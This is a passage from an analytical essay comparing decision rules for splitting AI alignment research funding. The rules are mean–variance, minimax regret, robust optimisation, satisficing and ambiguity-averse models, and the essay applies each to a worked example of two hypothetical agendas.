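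### The case for using it in research funding

A covariance matrix records which agendas tend to fail together, which the curves in the S-Process do not. To fill one in, grantmakers have to identify which of their agendas add little diversification because they share the same risks, as stocks in sixty railways would. They need to specify only expected values, variances and covariances, not every possible outcome.

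Mean–variance allocations also shift less abruptly as beliefs change. Under expected value, the whole budget in the hedging case moves from B to A once q passes 3/7. At λ = 0.1, a mean–variance funder gives A 20% at q = 0.4, 49% at q = 0.5 and 80% at q = 0.6. That still seems like a lot of movement for a number nobody can estimate to within 0.1, but it is better than moving the whole budget at once.

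People in AI safety often talk about portfolios without having the mean–variance rule in mind. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued that research teams should work from different assumptions, because this "makes it more likely that at least some of us will be right". For example, researchers disagree about how closely future AI systems will resemble present ones. Those who expect a close resemblance test existing systems, while those who do not tend to derive safety properties from first principles. Researchers also disagree about whether to specify a safety concept directly or have a system learn it from data, and about whether future systems will consist of separately trained parts.

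On this view, a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. Krakovna defended the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's controversial work because it rested on a combination of assumptions no other group was exploring. She also suggested that grantmakers consider a lottery among proposals that pass a quality filter.

Krakovna's argument for funding agendas that differ is a good one, but it concerns the chance that at least one of them is right, and raising that chance can also raise the variance. Suppose a funder scores 1 if at least one approach is right, which has probability p, and 0 otherwise. The variance of the score is p(1 − p), so one agenda with a 10% chance has a variance of 0.09. If the funder can add a second, independent agenda with the same chance, without weakening the first, p rises to 19% and the variance rises to about 0.15.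 Krakovna would welcome the second agenda, but a mean–variance funder with λ above about 2.8 would reject it, even though it can only help.

Krakovna's reasoning is closer to expected value with diminishing returns, which a risk-neutral funder can accept. A second correct approach adds less than the first, so money does more good when it covers an assumption that no funded agenda covers yet.

### Large successes and long shots

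Variance counts a result far above the average as heavily as one equally far below it. Karl Borch used this in 1969 to argue that the mean–variance rule was illogical, and Johnstone and Lindley illustrate his argument with two lottery tickets. Each ticket has a 50% chance of losing 5, but otherwise the first pays 25 and the second pays 45. The second ticket is obviously better, but its variance is 625 and the first ticket's is 225. At λ = 0.05 a mean–variance investor values both at 4.375, and at any higher λ the investor chooses the worse ticket. The rule has the same problem with Agenda A, which never does any harm. At any λ above 0.4, the funder would rather do nothing than fund it.

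Boyd and colleagues accept that the objection is valid on its face, but reply that mean–variance portfolios avoid it when investors choose sensible parameters and have reasonable data. Another remedy is to discard every option that is plainly worse than another before applying the rule, which would remove the first lottery ticket. Johnstone and Lindley trace this remedy to work from 1969.

It would not help with long shots, where a pair of numbers leaves out too much. Consider two grants:

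- The first has a 5% chance of removing 4 points of risk and otherwise does nothing.
- The second has a 95% chance of removing 0.4 points and a 5% chance of adding 3.6 points.

Suppose two grants each have an expected value of 0.2 points and a variance of 0.76. A mean–variance funder is indifferent between them at any level of risk aversion λ. The first is a typical "hits-based" grant, which usually achieves little but occasionally does a lot of good. The second usually does slightly more good than the first but occasionally does serious damage. Neither is plainly worse, but a funder ought to care which one it is making.

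Markowitz knew that his mean–variance rule ignored this kind of lopsidedness. He thought the rule suited investment better than speculation and recommended it to institutions that want to avoid gambling. Many alignment grants are speculative in this sense.

### Agreement with expected utility

Most decision theorists think a rational person assigns a utility to each outcome and maximises the average utility. Mean–variance choices match this exactly only in two special cases. The first is quadratic utility, such as R − (λ/2)R² for a payoff R. This utility peaks at R = 1/λ, so at λ = 0.1 a funder would regard removing 12 points of risk as worse than removing 10. The second is when payoffs follow a normal or other elliptical distribution, because the mean and variance then determine everything a risk-averse person cares about. The payoffs of an agenda that either works or fails do not follow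 an elliptical distribution.

In *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility* (2014), Markowitz replies that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In practice, a careful choice among efficient portfolios need only come close to maximising expected utility, and for ordinary investments it usually does. In *Topics in Applied Investment Management*, Markowitz (2012) reports a test he ran with Haim Levy in 1979. For a logarithmic utility function, they compared the true expected utility of various holdings with an approximation based on the mean and variance. The correlation between the two was 0.997 across the annual returns of 149 investment companies. It was 0.880 for 97 individual stocks, but 0.998 for small portfolios of five or six stocks. Another study he cites found that the approximation worked well even for portfolios of ten call options, which, like research bets,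 often end up worthless and are sometimes very valuable.

The approximation works when outcomes are not "too spread out", as Markowitz puts it. Whether alignment agendas meet that condition depends on how large a success could be. The table compares the rule at λ = 0.1 with an exponential utility function under which each point of risk removed is worth roughly 10% less than the one before. In the second row, world G has enough risk for A to remove 40 points there instead of 10.

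| A's payoff in G | Hedging case, mean–variance | Hedging case, exponential utility | Correlated case, mean–variance | Correlated case, exponential utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 49% | 44% | 49% |
| 40 | 42% | 51% | 38% | 68% |

With the original payoffs, the mean–variance rule is a good substitute for expected utility. When the payoff from A's success is four times as large, the funder with exponential utility gives A more than before, but the mean–variance funder gives it less. The rule is therefore least reliable for agendas with very large potential payoffs, which hits-based funders most want to find.

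### Choosing λ

An investor can set λ according to how much risk they are comfortable with, but a foundation cannot if Snowden is right that a donor's peace of mind is no reason to give strangers less. Boyd and colleagues call the parameter "less interpretable" than a target level of risk, but nothing determines that target for a public good either. The choice of λ matters because, in the correlated case, A's share falls from 100% to zero as λ rises from 1/15 to 1/6.

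Working backwards from a preferred split does not solve the problem of choosing λ. A funder who wants to give A 60% in the hedging case can calculate that this implies λ = 0.065, but this value only restates the preference.

A better way to choose λ is to ask how quickly extra units of the payoff decline in value, since for small risks λ is approximately that rate. If the payoff is the number of trained researchers, the thousandth may well be worth less than the hundredth, which is a reason for a positive λ. If the payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and all catastrophes are equally bad, each extra unit is worth the same, so λ should be zero and the rule is again to maximize expected value.

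### Errors in the inputs

Best and Grauer (1991), in *On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means*, found that the shares in an efficient portfolio can change drastically when an investor slightly revises the expected return of one asset. The two-agenda example shows how. Suppose the funder misjudges A's expected value by one point but gets its variance and covariance right. At λ = 0.1, the shares become:

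| A's expected value, as the funder estimates it | Share to A, hedging case | Share to A, correlated case |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 0% |
| 5 | 49% | 44% |
| 6 | 69% | 100% |

Agendas whose payoffs move together are close substitutes, so a small apparent advantage is enough to justify moving all the money. In the correlated case, overestimating A's expected value by half a point gives A the whole budget. These errors change the allocation a lot but do less harm to the result. If A's true expected value is 5, none of them reduces the funder's expected payoff minus the variance penalty by more than 0.14 points. Larger errors do disproportionately more harm, and an estimate within one point would be remarkably good for an alignment agenda.

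The number of estimates also grows quickly with the number of agendas. For the 18 research directions in *A genealogy of AI safety*, a funder would need 18 expected values, 18 variances and 153 covariances. Markowitz suggested that investors start from past returns and adjust them by judgement. Alignment agendas have no comparable record, and Boyd and colleagues warn that even investors can do badly if they use past averages as their estimates. They recommend changing the optimisation to rely less on the estimates, for example by limiting the portfolio's exposures. A research funder could do this by capping each agenda's share.

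Uncertainty about the probabilities does not by itself change the allocation. Markowitz's 2012 article explains that the variance of a return should include uncertainty about its expected value. Suppose the funder thinks q is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. Agenda A then has an expected value of either 3 or 7, with a variance of 21 either way. The spread between 3 and 7 adds another 4, which brings the total variance to 25. A would have the same variance if the funder knew that q was exactly 0.5, so the funder would divide the money the same way in both cases.

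## Robust allocation rules

A funder needs a single probability for world G to maximise expected value or apply the mean–variance rule. Robust rules do without one, or use it only as a starting point. The funder lists the possible cases and looks for a split that would turn out tolerably well in all or most of them. Markowitz seems to have handled his own savings this way. When asked how he invested, he answered "My intention was to minimize my future regret", and said he had split his money equally between bonds and shares (Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal, 2011, *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*).

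### Minimax regret

An option's regret is how much less it yields than the option that turns out to be best. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, a rule now called minimax regret. The economist Charles Manski has since applied it to medical and public policy, where the evidence is often too weak to support a single set of probabilities.

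In the hedging case, suppose the funder gives A a share x of the budget and B the rest. In world G, giving everything to A would have been best, so the regret is 10 − [10x + 2(1 − x)] = 8(1 − x). In world H, giving everything to B would have been best, so the regret is 6 − 6(1 − x) = 6x. Raising x lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at x = 4/7, or about 57%. The funder then falls about 3.4 points short of the best result in either world, compared with up to 6 points if it gives everything to A and up to 8 if it gives everything to B.

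The funder splits the budget even though payoffs are proportional to money. Expected value is a straight line in x, so it is highest at one end. Regret in each world is also a straight line, but one line rises with x and the other falls. The larger of the two regrets is therefore V-shaped, and it is lowest where the lines cross.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) gives a general version for a planner dividing patients between two treatments. Let M₁ be the most the planner could lose by using the second treatment when the first is better, and M₂ the most they could lose by the opposite mistake. The first treatment gets a share of M₁/(M₁ + M₂), which is strictly between 0 and 1 whenever either treatment might be better. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that the largest regret is M₁M₂/(M₁ + M₂) with splitting and the smaller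 of M₁ and M₂ without it.

Manski defends splitting people between treatments as a way to balance two possible errors. A planner who gives everyone the same treatment avoids one error completely but risks making the other for everyone. Maximin instead ranks options only by their worst payoff, so a planner who knows only the range of each treatment's results would give everyone the treatment with the higher minimum.

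A funder can also apply minimax regret to a range of probabilities, measuring regret in expected points. In the hedging case, A's advantage over B is 14q − 6 points, which ranges from −1.8 at q = 0.3 to 5.2 at q = 0.8. The maximum regret is smallest when A gets 5.2/(5.2 + 1.8) of the budget, or 74%.

| What the funder treats as possible | Share to A, hedging case | Largest regret | Share to A, correlated case | Largest regret |
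|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds G and H | 57% | 3.4 | 67% | 1.3 |
| Every q from 0.3 to 0.8 | 74% | 1.3 | 93% | 0.2 |

In the correlated case, a very cautious mean–variance funder gives A nothing, but a minimax-regret funder gives it most of the budget. Both agendas do badly in world H, so a funder who backed A would score only 2 points less there than one who backed the other agenda. Minimax regret guards against choosing the wrong agenda but offers little protection when every choice is poor.

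If the best guess of q = 0.5 is right, the 57% split removes 4.57 points in expectation, fairly close to the 5 points from giving everything to A. With square-root returns in the hedging case, the minimax-regret share falls to about 50%, and the largest regret falls to 1.7 points.

Suppose instead that the funder knows the range of each agenda's payoffs but doesn't know whether the two succeed together. The largest regrets come from the combinations in which one agenda does well and the other badly. These combinations are the same as in the hedging case, so A again gets 57%.

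Splitting can also help a planner learn. Manski recommends "adaptive diversification", in which the planner observes how each treatment performs and revises the shares. This is easier with patients, whose health the planner can measure, than with research meant for AI systems that do not exist yet.

### An option that gets no money

A standard objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. If the hedging case also includes agenda C, which removes 9 points of risk in world H but adds 4 in world G, the best possible result in H rises from 6 points to 9. A funder who gives A a share x of the budget and C nothing then has a regret of 3 + 6x in H, which equals the regret in G at x = 5/14. Moving money from A or B to C would raise the largest regret, so C gets nothing. But including C as an option cuts A's share from 57% to 36%, which moves about 21%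 of the budget to B.

One reply is that a menu can carry information. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant may prefer chicken to steak, then see frogs' legs on the menu, conclude that the chef is skilled, and order the steak. Similarly, a serious proposal for C might suggest that world H is easier to deal with than the funder thought. But that would be a reason to revise B's payoff, which has not changed in the example.

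A better reply is that C is relevant to regret, because it increases how much we lose if we are wrong about H. Only an option that would be the best choice in some possible world can have this effect, so adding a worse version of A or B would not change the regret of any option.

This makes the rule consistent, but it does not show that a funder should care about regret. People at risk from AI gain the same protection from a given split whether or not C was on the list. Supporters of B could also increase its share by getting someone to propose C. A funder who uses minimax regret should at least settle the list of agendas before calculating shares, then check whether removing the unfunded agendas changes the split.

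### Guarding against a wrong best guess

In distributionally robust optimisation, the funder starts with a best guess at the probability distribution of the agendas' payoffs. It then considers every distribution within a chosen distance (the ambiguity radius) of that guess and picks the split with the highest worst-case expected payoff. A radius of zero means the funder trusts the guess completely.

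The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. In its simplest version, moving a probability of 0.1 by 2 points adds 0.2 to the distance. Hsieh and Gan (2026) explain in *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* that probability can move to payoffs the best guess did not include, not only between known scenarios. That is attractive under deep uncertainty because the funder's list of outcomes is probably incomplete.

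Pflug and colleagues proved that the best portfolio approaches an equal split as the radius grows. In their setting, a portfolio's worst-case risk is its risk under the best guess plus a penalty, Cκ‖w‖, where κ is the radius, C is a constant set by the risk measure, and ‖w‖ is larger when the shares are more concentrated. At a large enough radius, the penalty outweighs any differences between the options, and equal shares minimize it.

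For a risk-neutral funder in the two-agenda example, one version of the distance gives the problem of maximising

4 + x − κ√(x² + (1 − x)²).

The square root is 1 when one agenda gets everything and about 0.71 when each gets half. The funder gives everything to A up to a radius of 1 point. A's share then falls to 69% at a radius of 2, 57% at 5 and 54% at 10. The shares are the same in the hedging and correlated cases because this funder does not care about variance.

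Convergence to the equal split can be much faster for investors. Pflug and colleagues used 151 weeks of returns on seven stock, bond, property and gold indices, and measured risk as the average of the worst losses. The equal split became exactly optimal at a radius of 0.026, equivalent to a total shift of 2.6 percentage points in weekly returns across the seven indices.

### Whether the equal-split theorem applies to research

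Some of the theorem's conditions are easy to meet. The theorem covers many measures of risk, including expected value and combinations of the mean and standard deviation. The original proof allows negative amounts of an asset, which a research funder cannot hold, but *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization* (Pflug and Pohl, 2017) describes the same result without them.

More seriously, the proof allows payoffs to be arbitrarily bad. In the example, at a radius of 10, A and B each add about 2.6 points of risk on average under the worst distribution. Alignment research can do harm, but an agenda cannot remove more risk than exists or push the risk above 100%. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) shows that the equal split is still the limit when no asset can lose more than 100%, but it leaves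 the possible gains unlimited.

The conclusion can be very different when payoffs are limited on both sides. Hsieh and Gan prove that once the radius covers the whole range of possible payoffs, the whole budget goes to the option whose worst possible payoff is highest. If A can never remove less than 0 points and B never less than 2, B gets the whole budget in both cases. If their worst payoffs were equal, every split, including the equal one, would be equally good.

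The theorem also treats all options as equally ambiguous. *even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity*, an EA Forum post, applies the result to donations and limits even splitting to cases where ambiguity is high and similar across options. Research agendas seldom meet this condition. If the funder is twice as uncertain about A's payoff as about B's, A's share in the example approaches 20% instead of 50%. A new theoretical agenda would then lose funding to an established one simply because it is harder to judge.

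The same post argues against responding to deep uncertainty by doing nothing. If doing nothing is as ambiguous as the other N − 1 options, it should get only 1/N of the money. But holding money back removes exactly zero points of risk, so by that measure it is not ambiguous. If the funder in the example could hold money back, it would fund neither agenda once the radius passed 6.4 points, so enough caution about the model leads to the inaction that the post argues against.

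What the funder is unsure about also matters. Pflug and Pohl examine investors who know the distribution of each asset's returns but not how the returns move together. In the worst case, all the assets rise and fall together, so diversification has no benefit. For a broad class of risk measures, an investor who knows nothing about the correlation should put everything into the best single asset.

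Suppose, for example, that a funder scores each agenda by its expected payoff plus a quarter of its payoff in its worse world. A scores 5 and B scores 4.5, so a funder with no idea how their outcomes are related gives everything to A. If the funder instead adds the full payoff in the worse world, A scores 5 and B scores 6, so everything goes to B. Under minimax regret, a funder with the same ignorance splits the money, because the worst cases are those in which one agenda succeeds and the other fails.

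Alignment funders are usually unsure about each agenda's own prospects as well as the correlation between agendas, so this condition of the equal-split theorem fits them better than the others. The theorem still doesn't justify equal shares for research agendas in general, because payoffs are limited and some agendas are more ambiguous than others.

A large radius can also reduce returns if the best guess was informative. Hsieh and Gan tested the method on 475 large American companies and a safe asset from 2021 to 2025, rebalancing every month. The portfolio with the largest radius gained 81%, almost the same as an equal split at 83%, while the portfolio with the smallest gained 477%. The test included only stocks with complete price records to the end of the period, and five years is short, so the gap may be weak evidence about other markets.

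### Robust satisficing

Someone who cannot identify the best option may still be able to find one that is good enough. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends robust satisficing, which means deciding what outcome would be satisfactory and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research institute RAND developed a related method called robust decision making. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application, in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two. They built a model of energy users and selected 1,611 plausible combinations of its settings. They then varied the five settings that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret in every scenario.

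The combination could outperform the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and either the new technologies benefited from scale or people learned about them by adopting them. The last step is to search the wider set of possible settings for cases that would overturn the recommendation, and to repeat the analysis if there are any. Lempert and colleagues often present the method as a way to understand a decision, and leave the choice to the people responsible for it.

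To apply robust satisficing to the two-agenda example, suppose that removing 4 points of risk is good enough. In the hedging case, A's share of the budget must be at least 25% to remove 4 points in world G, and at most 33% to remove 4 points in world H. Any share in between is satisfactory in both worlds. If the funder instead requires an expected reduction of 4 points at every q from 0.3 to 0.8, A's satisfactory shares range from 23% to 44%.

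The rule does not choose among these shares. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that robust satisficing could be a necessary condition for a rational choice, with other considerations used to choose among the options that pass. Among the shares that pass, a funder could take the one with the highest expected value under its best guess, which would be 33% or 44%.

In the correlated case, every split removes at least 4 points in world G and none does in world H, so the funder has to use the range of q to choose between splits. Giving everything to A is good enough when q is at least 0.4, which covers 80% of the range, more than any other split. If the threshold were 3.2 points instead, only giving everything to B would be good enough across the whole range. At 3 points, every split would be good enough across the whole range. The allocation can therefore depend entirely on the threshold the funder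 chooses.

The allocation also depends on whether the threshold applies to payoff or regret. Lempert and colleagues often define a robust strategy as one with small regret across many plausible futures. If the funder in the hedging case accepts a regret of up to 4 points in each world, A should get between 50% and 67%. None of these shares would remove 4 points in both worlds. Mogensen and Thorstad argue against using regret to define what is satisfactory. A regret threshold would also make the answer depend on agendas that the funder rejects.

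Mogensen and Thorstad raise a deeper worry that robust satisficing may bring back the probabilities it was meant to avoid. To say that A is good enough over 80% of the range, the funder has to treat the values of q between 0.3 and 0.4 as equally important as those between 0.7 and 0.8, which looks like assuming a uniform probability distribution over q. They reply that if the evidence supports only a range, no single value in it is correct, so a measure of the range's size is not a probability that one value is true. They are unsure how convincing this reply is, and think the worry is harder to answer when the scenarios are worlds like G and H, since exactly one of them is actual.

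One argument for counting the scenarios in which an option is good enough, rather than those in which it is best, treats each plausible belief as a voter. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If a second, similar combination joins the ballot and splits the 60% evenly, the tax wins with 40% against 30% for each combination. Letting voters choose every policy they find acceptable avoids this split. Alignment has many closely related agendas, so a funder who counted only the scenarios in which each agenda is best could reject a whole approach because several teams were pursuing versions of it.

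This is a good argument for counting satisfactory results, but it is not evidence that people who do so make better long-term decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the methods are recent and that the effects of policies chosen with them will take a long time to appear.

### Which scenarios to include

Every robust rule depends on what the funder treats as possible. Under minimax regret, changing one end of the range for q can move a large part of the budget:

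| Values of q that the funder treats as possible | Share to A, hedging case | Share to A, correlated case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 62% | 78% |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 74% | 93% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 57% | 89% |
| 0.45 to 0.8 | 100% | 100% |

Only the ends of the range affect the allocation here, so evidence that made values near 0.5 much more credible would not change it unless that evidence also ruled out the extremes.

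Adding a possible world to the analysis can affect the allocation as much as changing the probabilities. Suppose the funder adds a third world to the hedging case. In this world, A speeds up dangerous AI development and adds 10 points of risk, while B removes 2. Minimax regret then gives A 40% instead of 57%, however unlikely the new world is. A satisficing funder with a threshold of 4 points would not change its split, because no split meets that threshold in the new world.

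The result of satisficing depends on how the funder divides the possibilities into worlds. With a threshold of 5 points in the hedging case, no split passes in both G and H. Splits that give A at least 38% pass in G, and those that give it at most 17% pass in H, so each group passes in one world. If the funder divides G into two worlds, one with fast AI progress and one with slow, and the payoffs are the same in both, splits that give A at least 38% pass in two worlds out of three. The minimax regret split would stay the same, because duplicating a world does not change the largest regret.

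Manski wants planners to build their list of possible worlds from credible theory and available data, and notes that this list contains only "known unknowns". In robust decision making, searching for counterexamples can find combinations the analysts overlooked, but only within the model they built. Little data exists to narrow the list for AI systems far beyond present ones, so the funder has to rely on judgement. Leaving out the world in which A backfires affects the split as if its probability were zero, while including it under minimax regret can move 17% of the budget even if its probability is one in a million.

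## Ambiguity-averse allocation

A funder who uses minimax regret compares each split with the best one available. A funder who uses an ambiguity-averse rule instead judges each split by how much good it does if the probabilities are unfavourable. Economists developed these rules to explain how people bet on coloured balls.

### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people make choices that no set of probabilities can explain. The best-known example, which Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) set out in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, uses an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People make two choices between bets that pay $100:

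- a bet on red, or a bet on black;
- a bet on "red or yellow", or a bet on "black or yellow".

Most people choose red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. The first choice implies that they think red is more probable than black, but the second implies the opposite, because yellow wins under both bets in that pair. Both times, people choose the bet whose odds they know. Red has a one-third chance of winning, while black's chance could be anything from zero to two-thirds. "Black or yellow" has a two-thirds chance, while the chance for "red or yellow" could be anything from one-third to certainty. Ellsberg thought that people act as if the worst case were somewhat more likely than their best estimate, though they do not expect it to happen.

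Ellsberg's other example has an urn with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on an urn they know is half red and half black. But someone who has to bet on the unknown urn can escape the ambiguity by staking half on each colour. If a full stake on the winning colour pays $100, the split stake pays $50 whichever ball is drawn, because exactly one of the two bets always wins.

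### The least favourable belief

A funder who cannot settle on one value of q can use a range of values and judge each split by its expected payoff under the least favourable value in that range. Gilboa and Schmeidler introduced this rule, called maxmin expected utility, in 1989. This rule is less pessimistic than looking only at the worst outcome, unless the range runs from 0 to 1.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on a person's choices. Uncertainty aversion means that someone who is indifferent between two options should like a mixture of them at least as much, as with the half stakes on red and black. Certainty-independence means that mixing two options with the same sure payoff should not change which one a person prefers. Standard expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any third option. That rules out Ellsberg's choices, in which the preference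 can change because the third option hedges one of the two and not the other. They proved that anyone who meets their conditions, which also include standard ones such as transitivity, chooses as if they had a set of probability distributions and ranked options by their lowest expected utility across that set.

In the hedging case, a funder who gives A a share x of the budget expects to remove 4.8 − 1.8x points if q is 0.3, and 2.8 + 5.2x points if q is 0.8. The first amount falls as x rises and the second grows, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at x = 2/7, or about 29%. Buchak's risk-avoidant donor chose the same split. This split is expected to remove about 4.3 points at either value of q, so the funder no longer needs to know q.

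Maxmin leads to diversification only when agendas hedge one another. In the correlated case they don't, and A gets nothing. Both agendas do better in world G, so the least favourable belief is q = 0.3 for every split, and at that value A is worth 3 points and B is worth 3.2. Whenever agendas do well and badly in the same worlds, one belief is the worst for every split. The funder then maximises expected value under that belief, which with proportional returns means funding a single agenda.

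Even then, the funder splits the budget only if the range of beliefs leaves open which agenda is better. In the hedging case, where A and B are equally good at q = 3/7 (about 0.43), the funder gives A 29% if the range includes 3/7, everything if the whole range is higher, and nothing if the whole range is lower. Raising the lower bound from 0.3 to 0.45 therefore moves A's share from 29% to 100%.

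Maxmin is easiest to justify when the evidence doesn't determine which split is best. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every belief in the set. With q between 0.3 and 0.8, no split in the example is objectively rational over any other, because A is better at high values of q and B is better at low ones. The funder still has to divide the money, and can do so by choosing the split with the highest minimum expected utility.

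The 29% split also depends on applying the rule to the funder's own contribution rather than to the total risk. Suppose again that without the funder, the risk of catastrophe is 20% in world G and 40% in world H. H remains more dangerous however the funder divides the money, so the least favourable belief is always q = 0.3. Under that belief, the total risk is 29.2% if everything goes to B, 29.7% with the 29% split, and 31% if everything goes to A. A funder who is averse to ambiguity about the total risk would therefore give everything to B. The same is true whenever the risk without the funder is at least 4 percentage points higher in H than in G, which seems likely because today's alignment methods fail in H.

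### Weighing the beliefs

Under maxmin, a belief that the funder finds barely plausible counts as much as one they find very plausible. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, replace the minimum with an average. In their model, the funder gives each plausible q a weight μ(q), and then maximises the sum, over all these values, of

μ(q) × φ(expected payoff at q).

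If φ is a straight line, this is the same as using the average value of q. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as the expected payoff rises, the funder prefers splits whose expected payoff varies less across beliefs.

Klibanoff and colleagues' 2003 draft gives the example of a manager who asks several experts for a venture's probability of success and gets different answers. The manager might guess that a given expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed. This guess rests on less evidence than a 20% chance in a lottery, so the manager might treat it with more caution. Alignment funders are often in this position because researchers they respect give them very different odds.

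The draft also shows that maxmin ignores every expected payoff except the lowest. Suppose a funder has four plausible beliefs, under which one option has expected payoffs of 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4, and another has 1.6, 1.6, 3.4 and 3.4. Maxmin ranks the options equally. A funder who weights the beliefs equally and has a concave φ prefers the first, because its expected payoffs have the same average but are less spread out.

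Now suppose that q is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and φ is the natural logarithm. In the hedging case, the funder maximises

½ ln(4.8 − 1.8x) + ½ ln(3.2 + 3.8x),

which is highest at x = 0.91, so A gets 91%. In the correlated case, the two expected payoffs are 3.2 − 0.2x and 4.8 + 2.2x. Moving the whole budget from B to A costs 0.2 points under the pessimistic belief and gains 2.2 under the optimistic one, so A gets 100%. Maxmin with the same two beliefs would give A 29% in the hedging case and nothing in the correlated case.

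The logarithm implies fairly mild ambiguity aversion here. The next table keeps the same two beliefs but uses φ(v) = −e^(−αv), where a higher α means more aversion.

| α | Share to A, hedging case | Share to A, correlated case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 100% |
| 1 | 42% | 33% |
| 2 | 35% | 0% |
| Maxmin | 29% | 0% |

As α rises, the shares approach those of maxmin, which Klibanoff and colleagues describe as the extreme case of infinite ambiguity aversion. At α = 1, the funder divides the money between A and B, even in the correlated case. Adding B makes the total less ambiguous because B is less sensitive to q than A is, although B does not hedge A in that case.

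Multiplier preferences, which the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed, are closely related to both models. The funder starts from a best guess and imagines an adversary who can replace it with a worse probability distribution, but who incurs a penalty proportional to relative entropy, a measure of how different the two distributions are. With a best guess of q = 0.5 and a penalty of 10 points per unit of relative entropy, A gets 49% in both the hedging case and the correlated case. Exponential utility gave the same shares in the comparison with the mean–variance rule, because it is mathematically equivalent to multiplier preferences. The adversary lowers q to 3/7 in the hedging case and 1/3 in the correlated case, the values at which A and B are equally good.

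All these models assume that the funder can list the plausible beliefs or at least start from a good guess. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) distinguishes doubt about which model is right from concern that the models themselves are wrong, which is closer to what alignment funders face.

### Familiar and novel agendas

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino (2012), in *Alpha as Ambiguity*, add ambiguity to the mean–variance rule. Their investor maximises

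expected payoff − (λ/2) × variance − (θ/2) × variance of the expected payoff across models.

Ordinary variance already includes uncertainty about the expected payoff, as Markowitz pointed out. The last term penalises that part of the variance a second time, and θ sets the size of the extra penalty.

Suppose a funder is splitting a budget between a familiar agenda and a novel one, which succeed or fail independently. Each removes 10 points of risk if it works and nothing if it fails, and the funder's best guess is that each has a 50% chance of working. The funder is sure of this figure for the familiar agenda, but thinks the novel agenda's chance could be either of two equally plausible values. The table shows the novel agenda's share of the budget.

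| Novel agenda's chance of success | Share when θ = λ | Share when θ = 10λ |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% or 70% | 46% | 28% |
| 10% or 90% | 38% | 12% |

The two agendas have the same expected value and ordinary variance in every row, so the novel agenda loses funding only because the funder knows less about its odds.

When the agendas are correlated, whether the novel one gets money depends on its alpha, the part of its expected payoff that its correlation with the familiar agenda does not account for. If holding money back removes zero points, alpha is the novel agenda's expected payoff minus β times the familiar agenda's, where β is their covariance divided by the familiar agenda's variance. Suppose the familiar agenda has an expected payoff of 5 and a variance of 25, and the novel one has an expected payoff of 4 and a covariance of 20 with it. Alpha is then 4 − (20/25)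 × 5 = 0, so the novel agenda gets nothing, even from a funder who doesn't mind ambiguity. If alpha is positive, the novel agenda gets some money however large θ is, though the amount falls as θ rises.

Maxmin can leave a novel agenda with no funding. If the novel agenda's expected payoff is somewhere between 3 and 7 points, the whole budget goes to a familiar agenda known to be worth 3.1, unless the novel agenda hedges the familiar one. Long shots do especially badly. Suppose a funder's best guess is that a speculative agenda has a 5% chance of success, but the chance could be anywhere from 1% to 9%. Maxmin uses the 1% figure, which cuts the agenda's expected value by four-fifths. An established agenda with a chance between 45% and 55% loses only a tenth, although its range is slightly wider.

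Ambiguity aversion can reduce diversification. In Klibanoff and colleagues' 2003 draft, an investor divides a dollar between a risky asset with known odds and an ambiguous one. A more risk-averse investor puts more into the ambiguous asset, because the two assets do not move together, but a more ambiguity-averse investor puts less into it. At one level of risk aversion, the investor puts 48% into the asset with known odds without ambiguity aversion and 64% when ambiguity aversion is strong. Maccheroni and colleagues also find that ambiguity about foreign assets leads investors to favour domestic ones. A laboratory that understands its own agenda best could favour in-house work for the same reason.

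Ambiguity aversion puts untried ideas at a disadvantage, and the field may need them. A new agenda has no record, so the range of plausible odds of success is wide. A funder who gives it little money for that reason also slows the research that would narrow the range. Some penalty might still be sensible if the optimistic estimates come mainly from the applicants, but the funder could then lower the best guess directly, without penalising every agenda that is hard to judge.

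### Changing plans and refusing information

An ambiguity-averse funder who plans how to respond to new evidence may not want to follow the plan when the evidence arrives, whereas an expected-value funder will. Suppose that, before the funder in the hedging case divides the budget, an experiment will point to the true world with probability 0.6 and the wrong one with probability 0.4. With q between 0.3 and 0.8, the best maxmin plan gives A 56% of the budget if the result points to world G and nothing if it points to world H. This plan removes an average of 4.67 points in either world, compared with 4.29 without the experiment.

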